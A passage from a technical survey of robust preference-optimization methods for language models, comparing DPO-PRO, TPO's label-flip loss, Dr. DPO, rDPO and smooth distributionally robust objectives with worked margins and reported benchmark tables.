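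For the comparison where 80 of 100 annotators chose A, the best margin falls from 1.39 under the ordinary loss to 1.00 at ρ = 0.03 and 0.72 at ρ = 0.1. A chi-square ball over the 100 labels would give the same result, because reweighting the labels of a single comparison is the same as changing its preference probability. With more than one comparison the two methods differ, because DPO-PRO can't shift weight from an easy comparison to a hard one, so it gives no guarantee for a subpopulation with unusual prompts.

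Close comparisons lose their signal altogether. At ρ = 0.1, the best margin is zero for every pair with q between 0.35 and 0.65.

The method takes little compute. Each pair has its own worst case, so the average loss over a minibatch is an unbiased estimate of the average over the dataset, whereas CVaR computed on 16 pairs is a biased estimate of the dataset's CVaR.

For a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1 and the divergence divides by zero. Kim and colleagues multiply the constraint through by q(1 − q), which shrinks the interval to a point, so DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO. DPO-PRO would therefore give no protection on most public preference data. Even five votes per pair may not help. If 20% of annotators would choose B, five annotators will all choose A about a third of the time, and DPO-PRO then treats the preference as certain. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing a label of 1 with 1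 − ε, which gives every pair the same coefficient.

### Results for DPO-PRO

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small language model, for one epoch on UltraFeedback. They used a reward model to set the true preference probability q* of each pair, then mixed in reversed preferences at rate a, so the training label was (1 − a)q* + a(1 − q*). The table shows how often a reward model scored the trained model's answers above the dataset's chosen answers, and the trained model's win rate with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

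| Loss | Reward model, no flips | Flip rate 0.3 | Flip rate 0.6 | GPT-4o-mini, no flips | Flip rate 0.3 | Flip rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.80 | 28.23 | 21.77 | 43.77 | 36.19 | 26.97 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.40 | 29.14 | 21.36 | 44.85 | 38.84 | 25.51 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.56 | 27.76 | 22.02 | 43.24 | 35.17 | 28.75 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.31 | 27.70 | 23.21 | 41.71 | 33.33 | 28.98 |
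| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.20 | 27.04 | 24.06 | 40.33 | 33.54 | 27.97 |

In Kim and colleagues' results, DPO and Dr. DPO both win more often than any DPO-PRO model at a flip rate of 0.3 and have a higher average reward, although the paper claims that DPO-PRO beats the baselines at every noise level on the reward-model measures. Without flips, DPO-PRO leads on these measures at the two smaller radii, but GPT-4o-mini prefers both baselines to DPO-PRO there and at a flip rate of 0.3.

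DPO-PRO leads under both judges only at a flip rate of 0.6, where the data favour the wrong answer. For example, if 95% of people prefer A, the training label for A is 0.41. Every label at this flip rate lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so with a radius of ρ = 0.1 the best margin is zero on every pair and the ideal DPO-PRO model ignores the data. Ignoring reversed data is sensible, but the unmodified starting model would do the same, and the table doesn't include that model. At a flip rate of 0.3 the majority label is still right, but the same radius makes the best margin zero unless at least 88% of people agree.

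The comparison with Dr. DPO also has problems. The batch size was two, so a method that reweights pairs within a batch could do very little. The appendix defines the Dr. DPO baseline as β' log(mean of e^(ℓ/β')). This uses KL tilting to give hard pairs more weight, whereas Dr. DPO gives them less. If the training code used this formula, the Dr. DPO row is mislabelled.

In a second experiment, Llama 3 8B was trained to write reward functions that decide which mothers in an Indian health programme receive calls from health workers. GPT-4o-mini compared each pair of functions ten times to produce a soft label. With no preferences flipped, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons against the training data's functions, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. At a flip rate of 0.3, the figures were 45.0%, 54.8% and 63.9%. Flipped preferences give a model no extra information about what people want, so DPO-PRO's rise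 of almost 29 points suggests that the test was small or training was unstable.

### Letting a yes-or-no label flip

A different ball works for single labels. Suppose the adversary may flip each recorded label with a probability of at most ρ. For a pair with loss ℓ(m), the worst case is the largest value of

(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + εm, for ε between 0 and ρ.

When m is positive the adversary uses the full ρ, and when m is negative it leaves the label alone, because a flip would lower the loss. So

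label-flip loss = log(1 + e^(−m)) + ρ max(m, 0).

For positive m the derivative is ρ − σ(−m), which is zero at

m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ).

The best margin is 2.20 at ρ = 0.1 and zero for ρ ≥ 0.5. Jian and Yang (2026) prove both formulas as the first two propositions of *TPO*. They use a Wasserstein ball in which a label and its flip are distance 1 apart, so the Wasserstein distance is the probability of a flip.

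Ordinary DPO has no best margin for a pair with one label, since a higher margin always lowers the loss. The label-flip loss puts a cap on it. On the ten-pair batch with ρ = 0.1, the pushes on the margins are:

| Pair | Margin | Ordinary push | Push under the label-flip loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.047 | −0.053 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.076 | −0.024 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.182 | 0.082 |
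| 6 and 7 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.169 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.278 |
| 9 | −1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 10 | −2 | 0.881 | 0.881 |

Training now lowers the margins of pairs one and two, whereas a hinge loss would only stop raising them. Pairs nine and ten get the same push as before. Their shares of the total rise from 24% to 30% and from 29% to 36% only because the other pushes shrink. KL tilting at τ = 1 gave pair ten 61% of the total.

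The loss doesn't focus on hard pairs, but it doesn't cancel the effect of pair ten's wrong label either. It guarantees only that if future users would reverse each recorded preference at most 10% of the time, the average loss on these ten pairs is at most 0.647, compared with 0.512 if nobody reverses any.

The label-flip ball and rDPO, the correction for an assumed flip rate, move the margin in opposite directions. rDPO removes flips that are assumed to be in the data already, which raised the best margin on the 80/20 comparison from 1.39 to 1.95 at a rate of 0.1. The ball adds further flips, which lowers the same margin from 1.39 to 0.94. rDPO is probably the better choice for a developer who thinks that a tenth of the labels are wrong, and the ball for one who expects future users to disagree with the annotators.

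### What TPO's tests say about the label component

TPO combines three balls, each with its own radius. One reweights groups, one shifts the prompts' embeddings in the direction that raises the loss, and the third is the label-flip ball. Jian and Yang also trained with each component alone, on pairs of generated texts whose labels came from a mixture of 20% anger and 80% fear. The shifted test used 80% anger. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged over three runs. The worst group is one of six clusters of embeddings.

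| Method | Same mixture, average | Worst group | Shifted mixture, average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.87 | 77.78 | 82.93 | 78.16 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.81 | 81.36 | 82.24 | 75.86 |
| Label component only | 85.64 | 78.28 | 83.28 | 79.99 |
| Prompt component only | 85.93 | 83.77 | 85.02 | 83.03 |
| All three | 86.95 | 85.12 | 85.44 | 82.34 |

On the shift it was designed for, the label component gained 0.35 points over DPO, less than the standard deviation of DPO's runs, and the prompt component gained 2.1. The label component's gain was similarly small on Llama-3.2-1B. The theory gives little reason to expect a larger gain, because the labels here follow from scores, so a change of mixture either leaves a preference unchanged or reverses it completely. Jian and Yang tried radii of at most 0.2, and at those radii the ball doesn't cover complete reversals.

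They also measured general ability after training on UltraFeedback, comparing a label radius of zero with small positive values while the other components stayed on. Scores improved most on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. They rose from 50.8 to 53.0 on the 1B model at ρ = 0.01, and from 77.6 to 79.6 on the 8B model at ρ = 0.005, but doubling the 8B model's radius to 0.01 lowered its score to 77.5. The cap can hardly explain gains at such small radii. At ρ = 0.005 the best margin is 5.29, and with β = 0.1 the model reaches it only when the log-odds of the chosen answer have risen by 53. Below the cap, the penalty subtracts only 0.005 from a gradient on the margin that starts at 0.5. Scores on difficult mathematics mostly fell, by up to 1.6 points. On the 1B model, TPO averaged 28.77 over six benchmarks, compared with 28.95 for Dr. DPO and 28.30 for plain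 DPO.

In the cleanest test of the label-flip loss, Jian and Yang switched off the other two components and reversed between 10% and 40% of the training labels, either at random or starting with the pairs that had the largest margins under the reward model. With random reversals, rDPO did best, as its assumptions would suggest, and the label-flip loss generally beat DPO and stayed close to Dr. DPO. When they reversed the largest-margin pairs first, Dr. DPO did well at low rates, but the label-flip loss beat every other method at high rates. One possible reason is that Dr. DPO gives most weight to pairs the model already ranks the same way as the recorded label, so once the model has begun to learn the reversed pairs, the weighting reinforces them. A cap on margins limits this effect. Jian and Yang picked each method's settings on clean validation labels, which a developer with unreliable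 labels wouldn't have.

*CompassDPO* (2026) reports a different ranking for random flips. On a safety dataset with up to 30% of labels reversed, Dr. DPO was the best of the existing methods. rDPO and cDPO (which smooths every label by the same amount) slowed the decline in performance, but still did noticeably worse at the higher flip rates. The two tests use different data, so it remains unclear which correction a developer should try first.

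An adversary could also have one budget of K flips for the whole dataset instead of a small budget for each pair. Flipping a pair with margin m adds m/n to the average loss, so the worst K flips hit the K pairs with the largest margins. With one flip on the ten-pair batch, the adversary reverses pair one, the easiest, and raises the average loss to 0.812. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) defends against up to K flips by an attacker trying to steer the model towards a chosen behaviour. Flipping a label changes the derivative of the pair loss by exactly 1, because σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1. In a log-linear model, a flip therefore shifts the gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the current parameters. The defence removes the K pairs whose flips could have the largest effect, or gradually reduces their weight. That effect doesn't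 depend on the pair's loss, so unlike DORO's filter, the defence has no built-in tendency to discard a rare pair just because the model hasn't learned it yet.

### Reweighting prompts after averaging the labels

The opposite restriction keeps the labels as they are and lets the adversary choose among prompts. Duchi and colleagues define the worst case over all subpopulations of prompts with a share of at least α, which equals

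min over η of [ η + (1/α) × mean over prompts of (expected loss on the prompt − η)+ ].

This is CVaR with the expectation over labels moved inside the positive part, so a single unlucky label can't put a prompt into the tail.

Suppose five people judge every pair in the ten-pair batch. They agree on the first nine, but on pair ten four choose the better answer and one misclicks. Pair ten's average loss is then 0.8 × 0.127 + 0.2 × 2.127 = 0.527, while pair nine's remains 1.313. These are still the two hardest prompts at α = 0.2, but the correct and wrong labels on pair ten nearly cancel, so pair nine supplies 90% of the total gradient magnitude. This loss does best on this batch, but it needs fifty judgements instead of ten.

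Duchi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a regression problem. In 15% of the data, inputs are negative and outcomes have no noise; in the other 85%, inputs are positive and outcomes are very noisy. A single line through the origin has to fit both groups, and the line with the lowest average error fits the minority poorly. The ordinary worst case mostly selects noisy points from the majority, whereas the worst case over inputs selects the minority.

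Repeated judgements make the loss easy to estimate, but the error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts or the number of judgements per prompt, whichever is smaller. With 100,000 prompts and five judgements each, the number of judgements limits the accuracy. Duchi and colleagues call repeated labels a gold standard that is often out of reach.

### The smoothness assumption and its price

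Without repeated judgements, similar pairs have to be used instead. Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss is smooth, meaning that it differs by at most L × d between two pairs at distance d. The adversary's weights must then be smooth too, so it can raise the weight of pair ten only by also raising the weights of pair ten's neighbours. Those neighbours have low losses, so the adversary gains little by doing this. If pair nine's neighbours come from the same neglected dialect, they have high losses too, and the adversary can raise the weights of pair nine and its neighbours together.

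In the version that a computer can minimize, part of each pair's loss can be moved to other pairs, with a penalty that grows with their distance. After these moves, only the loss above the threshold counts. An isolated high loss can be spread over its neighbours for a small penalty, but a cluster of high losses has few nearby pairs with low losses to spread to.

The developer has to choose L. As L grows, the penalty for passing losses between examples becomes too high, and the method turns back into the ordinary worst case, which is sensitive to wrong labels. If L is too small, the losses of a rare group blend into those of the majority. The method also needs a measure of distance, which for preference pairs would probably come from a language model's embeddings. Smoothness is doubtful under that distance, because adding "not" to a question barely changes its embedding but can reverse which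 answer is better.

Computation is another obstacle. The transfers need a variable for every ordered pair of examples, which is ten billion for 100,000 preference pairs.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of dimensions d grows. With n examples, the gap shrinks as n^(−(p−1)/(d+1)), where p is a setting between 1 and 2. Even with p = 2 and ten dimensions, halving the gap takes about 2,000 times as much data, and embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. Duchi and colleagues think this is too pessimistic, because their method reached low worst-case losses in higher dimensions on tasks such as judging lexical similarity and predicting reoffending. None of those tasks used preference pairs.

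The restriction also means that the method protects people who want different answers to the same question no better than the average loss does. Duchi and colleagues assume that people in every subpopulation would label the same input in the same way, and they acknowledge that an unmeasured variable can break this assumption. In preference data, the annotator is such a variable. The method suits groups that ask different questions, and DPO-PRO and the label-flip ball don't protect those groups at all.

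The uncertainty can also be about the rewards. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) puts an interval around each answer's estimated reward, wider for answers with few comparisons, and optimizes for the lower end. This makes the language model less likely to give poorly tested answers. The method raised the return in a small simulated grid world from 0.570 to 0.609. A simplified version applied to a trained language model did not change its accuracy on human preferences, which stayed at 58%.
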